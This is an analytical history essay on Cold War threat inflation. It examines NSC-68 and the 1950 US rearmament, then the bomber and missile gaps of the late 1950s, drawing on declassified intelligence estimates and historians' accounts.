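On January 31, 1950, Truman told the State and Defense Departments to re-examine American strategy. Paul Nitze, the new head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the joint group, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson backed him. The group's report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), stayed secret until 1975.

Nitze's group argued that Soviet leaders were bent on dominating the world and had growing means to do so. Its most precise warning was that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough for a surprise attack that could gravely damage the United States. Planners came to treat 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

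NSC 68 considered four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength across the non-communist world. It rejected war, including a preventive attack, and recommended the build-up. It said the government might have to put off "certain desirable programs" at home to pay for this, but did not estimate the cost. Truman asked for estimates in April, and the Defense Department did not finish them until September.

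The paper gave no cost estimate, which made it easier to accept, since an official could endorse its warning without choosing between rearmament and a balanced budget. On May 23, Truman told his budget staff that the programme "was definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". He may have been agreeing to something much smaller than Nitze had in mind.

### How much did NSC-68 exaggerate?

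The forecast of 200 bombs came from the intelligence agencies, so it was within the range that informed people found plausible at the time. The balance of conventional forces in Europe is more disputed. In *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, the historian Raymond Ojserkis concludes that the Soviet Union was superior in conventional forces, although the Truman administration may have overstated the Soviet lead. He disagrees with historians who deny that the Soviet army was strong enough for an offensive in Europe.

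Some of the evidence that alarmed Nitze was thin. *NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze study *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes him reporting in February 1950 "the informal opinion of the Joint Chiefs" that the Soviet Union could attack without the usual signs of mobilisation. Anyone who accepted this opinion could not be reassured by the absence of those signs, and so lost one of the main ways of finding out that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

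The paper's account of Soviet intentions was its weakest part, and two of the State Department's leading Soviet specialists were much less alarmed. George Kennan, whom Nitze had replaced, objected at the time. He saw containment as mainly political and diplomatic, and had argued that two or three Marine divisions could handle the military side. Charles Bohlen, writing with hindsight in a 1973 memoir, blamed the spread of American bases around the world on "our overinterpretation of Communism's goal".

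A magazine introduction to Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (NSC-68, 1950) quotes Acheson as saying that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. This unusually frank admission suggests that the drafters chose their tone for effect. Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007) counts early estimates of the Soviet threat as threat inflation because officials' public claims contrasted sharply with what they knew privately. This charge doesn't quite fit NSC-68, which was a private document. The better comparison is with another secret State Department paper, an October 1949 review of world events that was much less gloomy than NSC-68 was six months later. The review reported no evidence that the atomic bomb would change Soviet foreign policy and described the United States as still having the upper hand.

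### The Soviet bomb as an earlier trigger

The Soviet Union's first atomic explosion, in 1949, complicates the test because it may itself have been a triggering event. Some historians count it, along with the communist victory in China, among several blows that led directly to NSC-68. Truman's directive of January 1950 supports this view, since it ordered the review in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bomb and possible hydrogen bomb.

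The political scientist Benjamin Fordham disagrees, mainly because of the dates. Truman announced the Soviet test in late September 1949, and a week later he approved a plan to cut the military budget. Fordham finds no evidence that the test converted anyone who favoured the cuts. The advocates of higher spending already held their views before the test. Nitze had been worried since the spring of 1949, when he worked with European officials who estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid.

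Fordham shows that the Soviet atomic test did not produce rearmament by itself, but it could still have mattered by leading to Nitze's commission to write NSC 68. This fits well with Birkland's distinction between putting an issue on the agenda and changing policy. The test may also have helped pass a smaller measure. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Congress passed a military aid act for American allies, largely as Truman had requested, after the alarming events of late 1949. So even before the Korean War, events had given the advocates of rearmament some help.

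### What Truman had accepted by June

Fordham explains the change between the autumn of 1949 and the spring of 1950 by a change in who was advising the president.

| Post | Autumn 1949 | Spring 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, Council of Economic Advisers | Edwin Nourse, who thought large deficits as risky as military weakness | Leon Keyserling, who thought the economy could afford more defence |
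| Director, Bureau of the Budget | Frank Pace, who had proposed the cuts | Frederick Lawton, who stayed out of the argument |
| Head of policy planning, State Department | George Kennan | Paul Nitze |
| Secretary of defense | Louis Johnson, enforcing the cuts | Louis Johnson, isolated |

Chance played some part in this, but the advocates of rearmament arranged much of it. In March, one of Acheson's deputies showed Truman NSC-68 and, at the same meeting, asked him to move Pace to another job. On March 22, Johnson heard what the drafters had written, lost his temper and ended the meeting in under 15 minutes. By the time he returned from a conference in The Hague, the Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries had approved the report, and he signed it too. If Truman had rejected it, he would have overruled most of his economic and foreign policy advisers and perhaps driven away internationalist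 bankers and businessmen whose support the Democrats needed.

There is good evidence that Truman went along with rearmament. In April, Johnson told colleagues privately that his economy drive was over and that he had shaken hands with the president on it. The White House counsel, Charles Murphy, was preparing a presidential speech on rearmament for early June. At the end of May, the staff dropped national health insurance, farm subsidies and the repeal of an anti-union law from their list of urgent bills. Fordham thinks they did this to win votes for rearmament, and in a book on the period ties the struggle over NSC-68 to the fights over Truman's welfare programme and McCarthyism. However, Congress had taken no positive action on the three bills, so Truman may not have given up much.

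Ojserkis thinks that Truman was still trying to trim the military budget on the day the war began. In May he had asked Johnson to look for another half a billion dollars in savings. Truman's later statements conflict. In July 1951 he told Congress that he would have asked for more military money even without the war, "though no doubt in smaller measure". In January 1953 he told a journalist that the United States would have "completely disarmed" if Stalin had not let the North Koreans invade. His actions in the spring of 1950 are better evidence than either statement, because he made the first while asking for money and the second after the war had changed the circumstances.

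The most likely way to reconcile the evidence is that Truman had decided to ask for more money than the existing plan provided, but far less than he later received. That would still be a success for an elite narrative, because even without an invasion, a few officials would have persuaded a president who cared about balanced budgets to abandon his economy drive.

Supporters of rearmament had made much less progress with Congress, where most members wanted further cuts. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican senator who had done most to secure his party's votes for Truman's foreign policy, was at home with cancer. A plan to consult five leading Republicans collapsed when a Democratic committee chairman objected, and many conservative Republicans refused even to attend the State Department's informal evenings for members of Congress. Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether the administration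 would have won the vote.

### The budget before and after the invasion

The best single measure is appropriations, the sums that Congress authorised the Defense Department to commit. Spending lagged far behind because ships and aircraft take years to build. The figures below are for fiscal year 1951, which began on July 1, 1950, six days after the invasion. They come from Ojserkis, who traces each bill through Congress.

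| Appropriation for fiscal 1951 | Passed or signed | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, drawn up before the war | September 1950 | 13.2 |
| First supplement | September 1950 | 11.7 |
| Second supplement, enlarged after China's attack | January 1951 | 16.8 |
| Fourth supplement | May 1951 | 6.4 |
| Total | | 48.2 |

(The third supplement contained no money for the armed forces, and the rows fall slightly short of the total because of rounding. Ojserkis gives $14.7 billion for the regular budget, but that figure doesn't fit his total. The table uses what remains after subtracting the supplements, which is close to the $13 billion that Fordham gives for the pre-war plan.)

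The total was more than three and a half times the pre-war plan. Truman's budget message of April 1951 (Truman Library, 1951) gives a similar figure of $47.6 billion for the year, including money that Congress had not yet approved. He also asked for $60.7 billion for fiscal 1952, and Congress voted almost exactly that. Shortly before the invasion, General George Marshall had warned Congress that unless it passed a $1.2 billion aid programme, America might have to become an armed camp spending as much as $30 billion a year. Within months, the administration was asking for more than $40 billion.

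In November 1950 the Joint Chiefs wanted far more money in the second supplement than Truman did, and he had their request cut to $10.9 billion. On November 25, Chinese forces attacked the American-led army in Korea. By December 1 the request had risen by more than half, to $16.8 billion, although no one had produced a new argument about Soviet ambitions.

Much of the new money was not for Korea. Ojserkis estimates that the war directly absorbed $40 to $50 billion of the $116.9 billion that the United States spent on national security in fiscal years 1951 to 1953. A September 1950 version of NSC-68 called for more than $40 billion a year until mid-1954, on the assumption that the fighting in Korea would be over by mid-1951. The war therefore seems to have opened what Kingdon calls a policy window for a programme that officials had already prepared.

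These figures make it very unlikely that the argument alone would have produced rearmament on this scale in 1950, but they don't rule out a smaller buildup that year or a large one later. Congress and the public had not rejected the argument, because nobody had properly presented it to them. NSC-68 was still secret in June and had no cost estimate. Ojserkis himself says that a similar incident might have had the same effect as the Korean War. The invasion was also new evidence that Moscow would let an ally start a war, so some of the extra spending was probably a reasonable response.

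### Restraining alarm

After June, the administration's difficulty was partly the opposite of the one Acheson's circle had faced in the spring. Casey (2005), in *Selling NSC-68*, argues that the administration often restrained public alarm rather than stoking it. Several details in Ojserkis's account support him. In the first days of July, Johnson ordered the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs to make no public speeches. Several senators hinted that the government should at least consider using the atomic bomb. When the second supplement came before Congress, members asked why the administration did not want money on the scale of the Second World War, and some asked why it did not widen the war in Asia. Marshall, by then secretary of defense, and his colleagues had to argue that the request was large enough.

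Officials sometimes raised alarm too. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the House in July 1950 that he was convinced war would follow if America failed to rearm. In his message of April 1951, Truman warned of a Soviet plan for world domination and of "another and more frightful global war", but also insisted on keeping the conflict in Korea from spreading. An administration that wanted a long, steady build-up needed the public to be worried enough to pay for it and calm enough not to demand a wider war. If Casey is right, presidential authority mattered in 1950 partly because it restrained public alarm, which Kaufmann's account of Iraq gives little reason to expect.

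### The first Committee on the Present Danger

Jerry Sanders, in *Peddlers of Crisis* (1983), puts more weight on salesmanship. In his reading, a well-connected elite sold rearmament to the country, and its main vehicle was the first Committee on the Present Danger. Three men announced the group on December 12, 1950, less than three weeks after China's attack: James Conant, the president of Harvard; Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War; and Tracy Voorhees, a former under secretary of the army. They said that the danger in the group's name was "the aggressive designs of the Soviet Union". (A separate group borrowed the name in 1976.)

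The idea of such a group had come up inside the government nine months earlier, in March 1950, when Nitze's team showed its report to sympathetic outsiders, including the banker Robert Lovett and Chester Barnard, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation. Barnard suggested people who might form a group to promote the programme. Lovett wanted "a much vaster propaganda machine" and proposed a similar list of elder statesmen. By the time the committee appeared, Lovett was deputy secretary of defense. These proposals don't prove that officials created the committee, but its founders were plainly giving the government help it wanted.

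The Committee on the Present Danger appeared too late to have caused the rearmament budget. By December 12, Congress had passed the regular budget and the first supplement, and the administration had submitted the second. Those three bills made up about 87 per cent of the year's total. Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), a hostile profile, describes a three-month "scare campaign" in 1951, after the largest increases had become law. Sanders's reading more plausibly explains how the build-up kept its support than how it began.

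The committee had a better chance of influencing policy on troops for Europe. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Truman had approved a substantial increase in American forces there in September 1950, on the advice of the Joint Chiefs, and that opposition in Congress was growing. On December 20, eight days after the committee's launch, former president Herbert Hoover argued in a speech that Europeans had the primary obligation to defend themselves, and a long public debate followed. The committee argued against Hoover's position in a series of radio talks. The administration won, and NATO's new force in Germany included four American divisions. But the president and the Joint Chiefs were already committed to the policy, and the country was at war, so it is hard to say how much the committee added.

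Its other main aim was universal military service. *'Present Danger' Group Will Stand Behind UMS* (Simmons, 1950) reports that the committee backed a plan to draft every man at 18, without exception, for up to 27 months, with some deferments for students in the first few years. Its members thought the danger of all-out war so serious that "all of our young men must have military training". Charles Cole, the president of Amherst College, objected that the plan would not provide enough men, and Conant answered that a large army would always need some long-term volunteers as well.

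Congress kept a selective draft and never adopted the committee's plan for universal service, even with a war under way and a friendly administration in office. Over the Christmas holidays of 1952, two years after the committee's launch, Conant and two colleagues were still making the case to President-elect Eisenhower, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant and Ike Discuss Possible Draft Changes*. Universal service was also the demand that would have burdened ordinary families most directly.

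## How did the bomber and missile gaps arise, and what did they achieve?

Rearmament after the Korean invasion left the United States with clear nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union. In the second half of the 1950s, many American officials, senators and journalists came to believe that the country was about to lose it, first in long-range bombers and then in ICBMs. They called these expected shortfalls the bomber gap and the missile gap, but neither gap existed. Declassified intelligence papers now make it possible to trace the estimates from the first sightings to the forecasts, and to compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

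### How a few dozen bombers became 700

Western analysts could see very little of the Soviet air force, so they valued the public displays at which new aircraft flew over Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Bison, a jet bomber that seemed to come close to the American B-52, first appeared at the May Day parade of 1954. At a display in 1955, ten Bisons probably flew round the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because part of any fleet is always under repair, analysts reckoned that 20 in the air could mean 40 in service.

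Accounts of this episode differ. The CIA's version dates the display to Aviation Day in one passage and to May Day in another. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), writes that ten heavy bombers of two types flew over the stand six times in July, so observers counted 60. On either account, the trick added a few dozen aircraft to the American count. Washington was alarmed by a forecast of hundreds, most of them based on assumptions.

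The derivation is easiest to follow in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960*, a National Intelligence Estimate dated May 17, 1955. The table gives the estimate's figures for the authorised strength of Soviet long-range bomber units.

| Type of bomber | Mid-1955 | Mid-1957 | Mid-1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, piston-engined | 1,160 | 400 | 0 |
| Medium, jet | 200 | 650 | 700 |
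| Heavy, jet or turboprop | 40 | 350 | 700 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The total stays at 1,400 because the analysts assumed it would. In a note to the table, they admitted they had no firm intelligence on the planned mix of aircraft. They had assumed that the number of places in long-range units would not change, that the Bear (a turboprop heavy bomber) was already in series production, and that the Soviet Union was making a major effort to build a massive intercontinental force. With the total fixed, new aircraft had to replace the old piston-engined bombers as they retired, and the analysts gave half of the 1,400 places to heavy bombers. Under these assumptions, an analyst could reach 700 after seeing only the first few aircraft. In 1954, analysts had expected only about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Now they expected 400, as well as 300 Bears.

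In March 1956 the agencies repeated the forecast in another Estimate, which the CIA reprints. They thought that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of that year. To have 700 by mid-1959, it would need to add 625 in 42 months, or about 15 a month. The reasoning had four steps:

1. Observers see what look like 20 Bisons, and analysts infer a fleet of about 40.
2. Analysts judge how many heavy bombers Soviet factories are capable of building.
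3. They assume a production rate that makes use of this capacity.
4. They assume that Soviet leaders want a large bomber force and will keep building at that rate until they have one.

The analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces. Because Soviet missiles would not be ready in time, they would have to rely on aircraft and would put a substantial effort into building long-range bombers. This is a sensible account of what an American planner would have done in the Soviet position. The analysts warned that the Soviet Union might change its production goals or concentrate on missiles instead, and that they could not be confident it would have the force they described. They then calculated that in mid-1959 it could launch about 815 bombers against the United States and that as many as 640 might reach their target areas.

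### The hearings and the photographs

Advocates of air power had wanted more bombers long before the Bison appeared. In January 1948, a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. The new forecast gave them a much better argument. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first secretary of the air force, held three months of hearings on air power in 1956. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, testified that from 1958 on the Soviet Union "is stronger than we are" and might therefore feel it should attack. The committee concluded that the Soviet Union already had more bombers in the B-52's class than the United States, and would achieve superiority in the air between 1958 and 1960 unless the Air Force got more money.

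LeMay's figures may have been plausible to informed people, since the intelligence agencies were forecasting 700 heavy bombers. But he told the public, in effect, that the matter was settled, when the analysts had said they could not be confident. That summer, Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested, a few per cent of the defence budget.

While the politicians argued, the CIA got its first good look at Soviet airfields from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, the U-2 made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to a passage from the CIA's history of the aircraft, reposted in the C&E Museum's *Metz, France*, the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but photographs of nine bomber bases showed none. The White House then felt able to refuse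 Air Force requests for more B-52s.

The official forecasts came down much more slowly.

| Year of estimate | Heavy bombers forecast for 1960 |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 700 |
| 1956 | about 800 |
| 1957 | 400–600, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100–200, including tankers |

The last two rows come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House staff comparison prepared for the president's staff secretary. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the actual figure was never more than 150 bombers, plus about 50 aircraft fitted out as tankers.

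Part of the delay was bureaucratic. By May 1957 the analysts knew that their forecast was failing. In an internal memorandum, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), they estimated the force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, about a third of the 220 aircraft they had predicted for that summer. They also doubted their figure of 800 for 1960, but they advised against publishing a separate correction, partly because the subject was "critical and contentious" and partly because better evidence might arrive within months. They preferred to start work early on the next annual Estimate. When it appeared, the services still disagreed. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the new figures too high, the Navy favoured the bottom of the range, and the Air Force wanted the same numbers to cover only bombers, with tankers counted in addition.

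Soviet industry could build bombers in large numbers. Garthoff notes that from 1954 to 1957 American analysts underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force while overestimating the heavy one. Most medium bombers could reach North America only on one-way missions, if at all, and were much better suited to a war in Europe or Asia. The analysts were roughly right that the Soviet Union would build many bombers, but wrong about which kind. They had misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted, so a better estimate of factory floor space would not have corrected the error.

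### Sputnik, the Gaither report and Khrushchev

The missile gap began with two real Soviet achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and in October the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Before then, American analysts had expected the first ten Soviet ICBM launchers to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly accurate. In December 1957, in what he calls a "somewhat panicked" reaction, they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961.

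Eisenhower contributed to the alarm by accident. Earlier in 1957 he had asked a group of outside experts, the Gaither committee, for a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians from attack. The committee went well beyond that brief. Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped write its secret report, which reached the president on November 7, five weeks after Sputnik. In December the *Washington Post* published a leaked account under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Readers could not see the report, but they knew the president's own advisers had written it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the report, like Sputnik, was very useful to Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960.

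The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then seemed to confirm American fears when he announced in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. On another occasion he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son later asked why he exaggerated so much, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Americans did believe in it. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history written for internal use, reports that in papers of January and June 1959 the agency's own missile analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

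### Forecasting launchers that nobody had seen

By the summer of 1959 there was some evidence that the Soviet Union was not running a crash ICBM programme. A panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by July, but there had been only 25, and the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate". To their credit, the members revised their view downwards even though several of them ran American missile programmes or worked for missile contractors, and so had an interest in finding a larger threat. They still thought that the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

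The intelligence agencies adopted the panel's view of the pace in an Estimate of February 1960. They again based their numbers on assumed factory output, using the output of one missile plant for the low end of their range and two for the high end. They expected 35 launchers in mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later, or 9 to 14 new launchers a month. The Soviet Union added none over that year. The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers it actually deployed.

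| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | up to 500 | none separate | none separate | 4 |
| Late 1958 | 1962 | 500 | none separate | none separate | 38 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
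| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

(The actual figures are Parkinson and Potter's, with the one for 1962 taken at mid-year. The Arms Control Association cites a count of only two Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960. The main figure for August 1960 is the CIA director's choice, because the agencies could not agree on one.)

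The United States made its first ICBM operational in September 1959 and had several dozen by the end of 1961. According to the Arms Control Association, it never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

Other agencies shared in the error, but the Air Force's long-range figures were by far the worst. In June 1961 its analysts were still predicting 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. Its February 1960 figure for the following year, however, was within the range that the other agencies accepted. Although the Army and Navy came much closer to the truth, their forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was still more than double the real number.

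In the spring of 1960, analysts examined about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch sites. They confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. They rated none of the others probable and four possible, and either could not judge the rest or thought them doubtful or negative. The CIA's missile specialists asked American contractors what a large-scale missile deployment required, and one of the specialists, Roland Inlow, estimated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would involve up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Spy planes had not photographed the whole country, so they might have missed some launchers, but it was much harder to believe that they had missed construction on that scale.

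The Air Force believed that American intelligence was failing to find a large Soviet missile programme that must exist. It had briefed other agencies on its own extensive list of suspected launch sites without handing over the supporting data, and an interagency committee chaired by an Air Force colonel had to request the data formally. When Soviet testing paused for a long period in 1958 and 1959, Air Force analysts thought the missile was finished and already going into service, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into trouble. If more tests are taken as a sign of progress and fewer tests as a sign of completion, no test record can count against the forecast. Such circular logic is one of Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation, and here it appears in secret papers that were not written to persuade the public.

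### How the missile gap closed

The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on May 1, 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers on a mission whose main targets included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The agencies disagreed more over the Estimate that followed in August than over any other in the series. They attached 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual services.

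Later that month a satellite in the Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space, but they did not settle the matter at once. The programme first photographed an ICBM site on a mission launched in December, and better pictures followed in the summer of 1961. Analysts gradually worked out that a new type of Soviet missile had exploded during launch at Tyuratam in October 1960. The unusual air traffic afterwards had probably carried doctors and coffins. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any ICBMs, although he would eventually have many.

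These discoveries showed that the earlier forecasts had rested on a mistaken assumption. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first ICBM, the SS-6, and had concluded that it would deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. Although it worked well as a space rocket, it was a poor weapon. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a successor. As with the bombers, American analysts had correctly identified a Soviet programme but misjudged what Soviet leaders intended to do with it.

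On September 21, 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers and that the number would not rise markedly in the coming months. The Air Force dissented, expecting the Soviets to rely on the SS-6 until newer missiles arrived. Four days later, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported the new figures in the *Washington Post*.

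### Was the mistake reasonable?

Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay for the CIA's historical programme, call the forecasts of Soviet ICBM strength "reasonable, although erroneous". There is a good case for this view, since the Soviet government concealed almost everything, it had tested an ICBM, and its leader kept insisting that he had many more. Garthoff writes that analysts thought underestimating the threat might bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean too much insurance. He also lists several things they underestimated, including Soviet ground forces and uranium.

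British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American intelligence did, although it worked from very similar and perhaps the same raw material. The difference lay largely in what each side assumed about Soviet plans. The British were not simply better at the job, since for most of the period they did rather badly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the kind that could reach Britain. Caution may have improved their ICBM estimates but worsened their estimates of these shorter-range missiles. Still, their ICBM estimates show that the evidence did not force analysts to forecast hundreds of missiles, and the lower figures from the American Army and Navy support this conclusion.

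The defence is also stronger for December 1957 than for the middle of 1960. At the earlier date, weeks after Sputnik, an analyst had good grounds to fear a crash programme. By the later one, there had been fewer tests than expected, the search for launch sites had found almost nothing, and a similar forecast about bombers had recently proved wrong. A forecast of 400 missiles was by then hard to justify, and one of 700 harder still. Bird and Bird include "biased analysis" among the main causes of the gap, which fits poorly with their general verdict.

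The question analysts were answering also changed. Until 1960, much of the debate concerned how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. In January 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress that earlier intelligence had described a theoretical capability, while the new figures described what the Soviet Union would probably do. A worst-case forecast can be useful to a planner who knows that it is one, but in the public debate, senators and journalists compared what the Soviet Union could build with what the United States was planning to build, so the Americans were bound to look slow. In June 1961, after the change of government, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau was still asking for an estimate of the largest force the Soviet Union could have.

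### What Kennedy believed and gained

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union had made the great breakthrough in missiles and was "going to be ahead of us" in these decisive weapons in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association says that he consistently misdescribed the trend. It quotes a study that found he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over what administration officials told him in open and closed hearings.

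Kennedy had reason to worry even without the Air Force's numbers. The CIA director's own preferred forecast that August was 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, and the Association accepts that the intelligence agencies had given Kennedy figures they later cut. His claim about the future was therefore within the range of informed opinion at the time, but like LeMay, he presented an uncertain forecast as fact. He may well have been sincere, since he had obvious reasons to believe the more alarming experts and few reasons to question them.

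No one can measure how much Kennedy gained from the issue. He won the popular vote by a fraction of a percentage point, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive, and the missile gap was only part of his case that the country had grown complacent. The gap quickly lost its usefulness after he took office. His administration was already backing away from it at a press briefing in February 1961, months before the agencies settled on the lower figure.

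### What the alarm paid for

The United States had begun the weapons programmes associated with the bomber and missile gaps before each scare started. The B-52 was in production before the 1955 air display. The Atlas, the first American ICBM, was in development years before Sputnik, and the Navy started the submarine-launched Polaris in 1956. At most, the gaps led the United States to build more of these weapons and to build them faster.

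The clearest effect of the bomber gap was the extra money that Congress voted in 1956, but the alarm had limits, as the White House's refusal of further B-52s shows. The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s, but it would have had reasons to want a large bomber force even if it had known the true number of Soviet bombers. LeMay's command planned to strike many targets and did not need to match Soviet bombers one for one.

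The response to Sputnik was broader. Bird and Bird report that the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time, and set up new science and engineering studies and financial help for college students. Much of this was a direct response to the satellite and would probably have happened even if nobody had forecast 500 missiles. The forecasts are more relevant to how many missiles the United States bought, but the record suggests that the gap did not drive the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, although its government had known since September 1961 that the gap was imaginary. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965. By then the American programmes had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress, and could continue without the argument that had helped to launch or enlarge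 them.

Garthoff adds that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed in all of the estimates, even though American estimates, and the weapons Americans bought because of them, could influence what the Soviet Union decided to build. Buying weapons as insurance against a Soviet buildup could therefore make that buildup more likely.

The bomber gap reached only the first level on the scale of action used for these cases, which is added spending. The missile gap contributed to a larger response, though a much less sudden one than the rearmament of 1950. Neither gap led to war.

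### Were the gaps triggered?

Sputnik fits the definition of a triggering event. It was sudden, everyone heard about it at the same time, and it showed that Soviet rockets could do something American ones had not yet done. The change in the forecasts is even easier to date than the change in policy after Korea. In March 1957 the agencies expected the first few operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, and nine months later they expected up to 500 by mid-1961. The missile gap therefore had a trigger, so it can't show what alarm achieves without a shock.

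Sputnik seems to have started the alarm over the missile gap, and a series of claims kept it going. Public concern was still strong in 1960, almost three years after the launch. By then the missile tests had become familiar, and advocates were relying on leaked estimates, Khrushchev's speeches and Senate hearings.

The air display of July 1955 is a much weaker trigger. It did no harm and revealed no new kind of weapon, since the Bison had appeared the year before. More importantly, by May 17 the agencies had already forecast 700 heavy bombers, so the display cannot have produced that number, although it may have made people readier to believe it. Sightings earlier that spring may have helped to produce the forecast. DeLeo and colleagues' point about indicators applies here, since a run of worrying sightings can have some of the effect of a single dramatic event. The bomber gap is therefore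 one of the better examples of a campaign that made progress without a real shock, though it won only modest gains from Congress.

### Why Eisenhower could not calm the alarm

Eisenhower was a popular former five-star general who had access to photographs his critics had never seen. If presidential authority and control of intelligence are as powerful as Kaufmann suggests, he should have been able to end both alarms. He tried, describing Sputnik as "one small ball in the air" and saying it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but his popularity fell sharply.

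Unlike the Bush administration in 2002, Eisenhower could not release the intelligence that helped his case. It consisted of photographs taken on flights that violated Soviet airspace, and he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. The bomber dispute therefore continued in Congress after the photographs had largely settled it inside the government.

Eisenhower also had less evidence than he might have had, partly by his own choice. According to the CIA's official history of the U-2 (1992), he halted flights over the Soviet Union on July 10, 1956. When CIA officials asked him in September to resume them, he said his main concern was the political risk. In October he complained that they had promised him the flights would probably go undetected and that "just the opposite had proved true". He thought world opinion would see the flights as provocative. In November he allowed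 a few over Eastern Europe and along the Soviet border, but still refused the deep missions the CIA wanted. The Powers incident later showed that this caution was reasonable. But proving that a country has no hidden missiles requires looking nearly everywhere, whereas one photograph of a launch site would have been enough to prove that the missiles existed.

Eisenhower's own officials made matters worse. In 1959 his secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority" in the near future. A year later, McElroy's successor, Gates, said that there was no gap. Lyndon Johnson, the leading Democrat in the Senate, opened a hearing on January 29, 1960 by demanding to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, explained repeatedly that the lower forecast rested on new evidence as well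 as a new method. He was largely right, but to a suspicious listener it sounded as if the administration had lowered the number just by changing how it counted. The hearing went badly enough that Dulles immediately ordered more work on the problem. Dulles himself still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, so the president could hardly tell the public that the danger was imaginary.

The executive branch was also divided. Air Force generals, including the new head of Strategic Air Command, Thomas Power, said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy America's retaliatory forces. Senators Symington, Jackson, Johnson and Kennedy supported them. The Army and the Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for money, had evidence and motives to contradict it, and did so in classified footnotes. Friedman's idea that rival interests will correct one another worked inside the government.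 It failed outside because the public heard the Air Force's warnings while the objections were classified.

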